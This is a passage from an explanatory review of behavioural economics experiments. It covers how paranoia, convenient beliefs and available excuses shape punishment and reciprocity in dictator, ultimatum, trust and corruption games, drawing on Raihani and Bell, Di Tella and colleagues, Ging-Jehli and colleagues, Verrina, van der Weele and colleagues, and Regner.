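Paranoia also had a direct effect on punishment that the ratings did not explain. This effect may reflect a stronger concern for one's own position. Paranoid participants gave less as dictators, where they had nothing to fear from the receiver. They also offered less in an ultimatum game, where someone who expected hostility should have offered more to avoid rejection. Lyn Ellett and colleagues had earlier found that paranoid people competed more in a prisoner's dilemma and attributed this to distrust, but Raihani and Bell's results suggest that self-interest may be a better explanation.

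Payoff comparison could explain much of the punishment too. A dictator who sends 20 cents leaves the two players with 35 and 25, and punishing brings both to 20. For every smaller donation, punishing narrows the gap by 10 cents and costs the punisher 5, so in Fehr and Schmidt's model anyone with an α above 0.5 would punish. After a donation of 25 cents, both have 30, so there is no gap to close. Someone who cared only about falling behind would therefore punish donations up to 20 cents, close to the average punisher's cutoff of 18.

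Suspicious people might mind payoff gaps more, see more hostility, or both, and this experiment cannot show which. Raihani and Bell call a difference in fairness preferences plausible but unexplored. They could have tested it by letting some receivers start with more than the dictator, so that they would still be ahead after a stingy donation. Suspicious receivers who still punished would be responding to the perceived insult or trying to extend their lead.

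In the ultimatum game, paranoid people were no more likely than others to reject at least one offer. They demanded slightly more on average, but the difference was reliable only when Raihani and Bell excluded people who had failed a question about the rules. Rejecting an offer of more than 5 cents cost more than punishing a dictator did, so believing that someone is malicious may affect behaviour mostly when acting on that belief costs little.

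### Thinking badly of someone because it pays

People may also hold a low opinion of someone because it suits them. Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, tested this in Argentina with a "corruption game". An allocator and a seller each had 10 tokens. The allocator could take some of the seller's tokens or give some away. At the same time, the seller chose the price at which the experimenters bought both players' tokens. In the main version, the seller could pick 1.50 pesos a token, or pick 0.50 and receive a private payment of 5 pesos. If the allocator moved no tokens, the lower price cut the allocator's earnings from 15 pesos to 5.

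Some allocators could move up to two tokens and others up to eight. Sellers did not know which limit their allocator had, so the limit should not have affected what allocators expected sellers to do. But allocators who could take eight tokens had more to gain from believing the seller was corrupt. Allocators guessed what share of sellers had taken the private payment and earned money if they were right.

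| Experiment | Sellers who took the payment | Guess by allocators who could move 2 | Guess by allocators who could move 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 49% | 69% |
| Second | 66% | 48% | 64% |

Allocators who could take more did so, and they thought worse of sellers. Di Tella and colleagues concluded that people avoid being generous by persuading themselves that others are not generous.

Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, noticed that the cynical allocators were the accurate ones. Those who could take little had much too high an opinion of sellers. This pattern actually follows from the kind of model that Di Tella and colleagues used to motivate their experiment. An early version by Di Tella and Perez-Truglia (2011) sets it out. Leaving aside any losses in the transfer, an allocator who takes t tokens maximises

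U(x₁ + t) + w(p) × U(x₂ − t) − μ × C(p − p₀)

where x₁ and x₂ are the starting tokens, p is the share of sellers the allocator believes to be greedy, and p₀ is the true share. The weight w on the seller's welfare falls as p rises. The last term is the discomfort of believing something untrue.

Suppose the allocator puts a weight of 0.6 on a kind seller's welfare and 0.2 on a greedy seller's, and that welfare equals tokens. If the seller keeps 10 tokens, the allocator gets 6 units of satisfaction from thinking the seller kind and 2 from thinking the seller greedy. If the seller keeps only 2 tokens, the allocator gets 1.2 and 0.4. Thinking the seller kind is more satisfying in both cases, but the advantage shrinks from 4 units to 0.8. The model therefore predicts that people will be too charitable, and that those who take a lot will be less so. It does not predict that anyone will be more cynical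 than the facts justify.

To test whether players were really cynical, Ging-Jehli and colleagues compared their beliefs with those of people who had nothing to gain. In their game, 80 first movers in Zurich could take any of a second mover's 10 chips. The second mover could then take chips back by paying half a chip for each, so a first mover who took all 10 was safe. First movers took 8 chips on average, and 50 of the 80 took all 10. Those who took all 10 expected to lose 8.2 chips if they took none, while the others expected to lose 4.2.

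That looks like a convenient belief, but a person who honestly expected the worst would also strike first. As a group, first movers expected to lose 6.7 chips, neutral observers guessed 6.3, and the true figure was 5.6. These differences could be due to chance, and the three figures were almost the same for most larger amounts taken.

Ging-Jehli and colleagues repeated the corruption game in Switzerland with more people. Again, allocators who could take more thought worse of sellers than those who could take less, but no worse than neutral observers did. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran another version with a larger sample than the original and did not find even this difference between allocators. If anything, the difference went the other way. Verrina concludes that self-serving beliefs about other people's choices are sensitive to details and hard to capture.

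Ging-Jehli and colleagues mention in passing another explanation for the original result, one that does not involve self-deception. Allocators who could take eight tokens may have had trouble remembering that sellers did not know this. The private payment was worth taking only for a seller who expected to be left with fewer than five tokens, since five tokens bring in 7.50 pesos either way. An allocator who forgot that the seller did not know would therefore reasonably have expected more corruption from someone about to lose eight tokens.

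The corruption game also doesn't show which motive the convenient belief serves. An allocator who believes the seller is corrupt can take tokens as punishment, which is negative reciprocity. But taking 5 tokens from a corrupt seller also leaves both with 7.50 pesos, so the same belief lets the allocator justify taking them as a way to equalize earnings.

### An excuse not to repay

The first mover may also be unable to tell what the second mover chose. Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2014), in *Resisting moral wiggle room*, created this doubt in a trust game. The first mover, or trustor, had €20 and could send none, half or all of it to the second mover, or trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee could then keep everything or return enough to make the two payoffs equal. In one condition, a computer chose at random if the trustee was too slow, and the trustor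 never learned who had decided. Trustees could therefore keep the money knowing that the trustor might blame the computer, or wait and let the computer decide.

The excuse had no effect, as 62.5% of trustees kept everything without it and 60.9% did with it. Only 2 of 256 waited too long. Van der Weele and colleagues also found no effect in a moonlighting game, although the same excuse strongly reduces giving in dictator games. They conclude that people who reciprocate are not mainly trying to look good to themselves or others.

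Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, found the opposite with students in Jena. Trustors could either take 2 for each player or let the trustee choose between 5 each and a selfish split of 6 for the trustee and 1 for the trustor. Everyone then played again, most in the other role.

| What the trustee faced | Chose the selfish split, first time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| No excuse | 1 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
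| A second trustee, either of whom could secure the equal split | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| A computer that chose at random if the trustee was slow | 8 of 20 | 5 of 18 |
| A computer that replaced half of all choices with a random one | 6 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Each excuse increased selfish choices in the first round. In the second round, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the last excuse seemed to have no effect. Regner gives more weight to the first round because experience with the game may have affected the second. But the groups are very small, and the result depends heavily on a comparison group in which only one person chose selfishly.

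Regner suggests that an excuse could have had little effect in the earlier experiment. Nearly two-thirds of trustees already kept the money openly, so few were left who would have liked to keep it but felt that they shouldn't. The cost of repaying may explain why repayment rates without an excuse differed so much between the two experiments. Van der Weele and colleagues' trustees had to give up €20 out of €50 or €40 out of €80, while Regner's gave up 1 out of 6. When repaying costs more, it may be that only people who really want to repay do so, and they need no excuse, whereas at a lower cost many people may repay from a mild sense of duty that an excuse can remove.

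An experiment by Regner and Astrid Matthey, which Regner summarises, supports this reading. Trustees planned their repayments under several sets of rules. Under some of these, the repayment might fail and the trustee would keep the money. The trustees then chose which rules would apply. Of those who repaid when the repayment was certain to arrive, 40% took the opportunity to avoid repaying.

Regner also ran a dictator game with the same two splits but no earlier act of trust. In that game, 5 of 15 dictators were selfish without an excuse, and 12 of 20 were selfish when a second dictator shared the responsibility. The same excuse raised selfish choices by 27 percentage points among dictators and 39 among trustees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the excuse seems to weaken any wish to be fair, whether the person is repaying trust or simply dislikes having more than the other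 person. In both experiments the generous choice also made earnings equal, so neither can show which of these two motives the excuse weakened.

There is some evidence that people are less likely to avoid repaying a kindness than to avoid ordinary generosity. Regner cites a study by Ulrike Malmendier, Vera te Velde and Roberto Weber in which people could opt out of a dictator game. About 30% opted out when the other person had first been kind to them, compared with 50% when that person had done nothing special.

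### How each process shifts the balance

If people assume that unexplained harm is deliberate, their retaliation should depend more on reciprocity and less on payoff comparison. In the earlier illustration of the taking game, a victim who is behind in earnings punishes if the chance that the harm was deliberate seems higher than 27%, and a victim who is level punishes if it seems higher than 67%. Suppose three victims suffer the same unexplained loss and put this chance at 20%, 50% and 80%. The first never punishes and the third, who is suspicious, always does. The second punishes only when behind.

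Someone who punishes as harshly when the intention is hidden as when it is plainly hostile can look as if they care only about earnings when they have actually assumed the worst. Experimenters can tell the two apart by adding a condition in which everyone knows that a lottery made the decision, which leaves no intention to suspect. The Hokkaido ultimatum games had this condition, and responders were almost as forgiving of offers that might have come from a lottery as of offers that certainly had. The average responder evidently did not assume the worst. Inaba and colleagues did not measure suspicion, so a few responders may have assumed the worst while the rest were forgiving.

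Doubt that serves a person's interests weakens direct reciprocity, and it can also affect payoff comparison. In Galvan and Sanfey's games with hidden endowments, assuming that the investor had plenty of money left justified returning less under both standards. The 23% of trustees whose choices best fit the lowest-trust assumption may have been using this excuse or may have been honestly pessimistic.

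People who take no part in the game could help to distinguish suspicion from convenient doubt. Raihani and Bell's paranoid participants saw malice even when they were only watching, whereas a convenient belief should disappear when there is nothing to gain from it. An experimenter could pay both trustees and observers to guess the hidden endowment. If people are suspicious, the same kinds of people should assume little trust in both roles. If they are using doubt as an excuse, trustees should assume less trust than observers do. Another group of trustees could receive the money from a lottery, with the other player's starting sum still hidden. Nobody would have trusted them, so whatever they returned would reflect generosity or how much they imagined the other player had earned.
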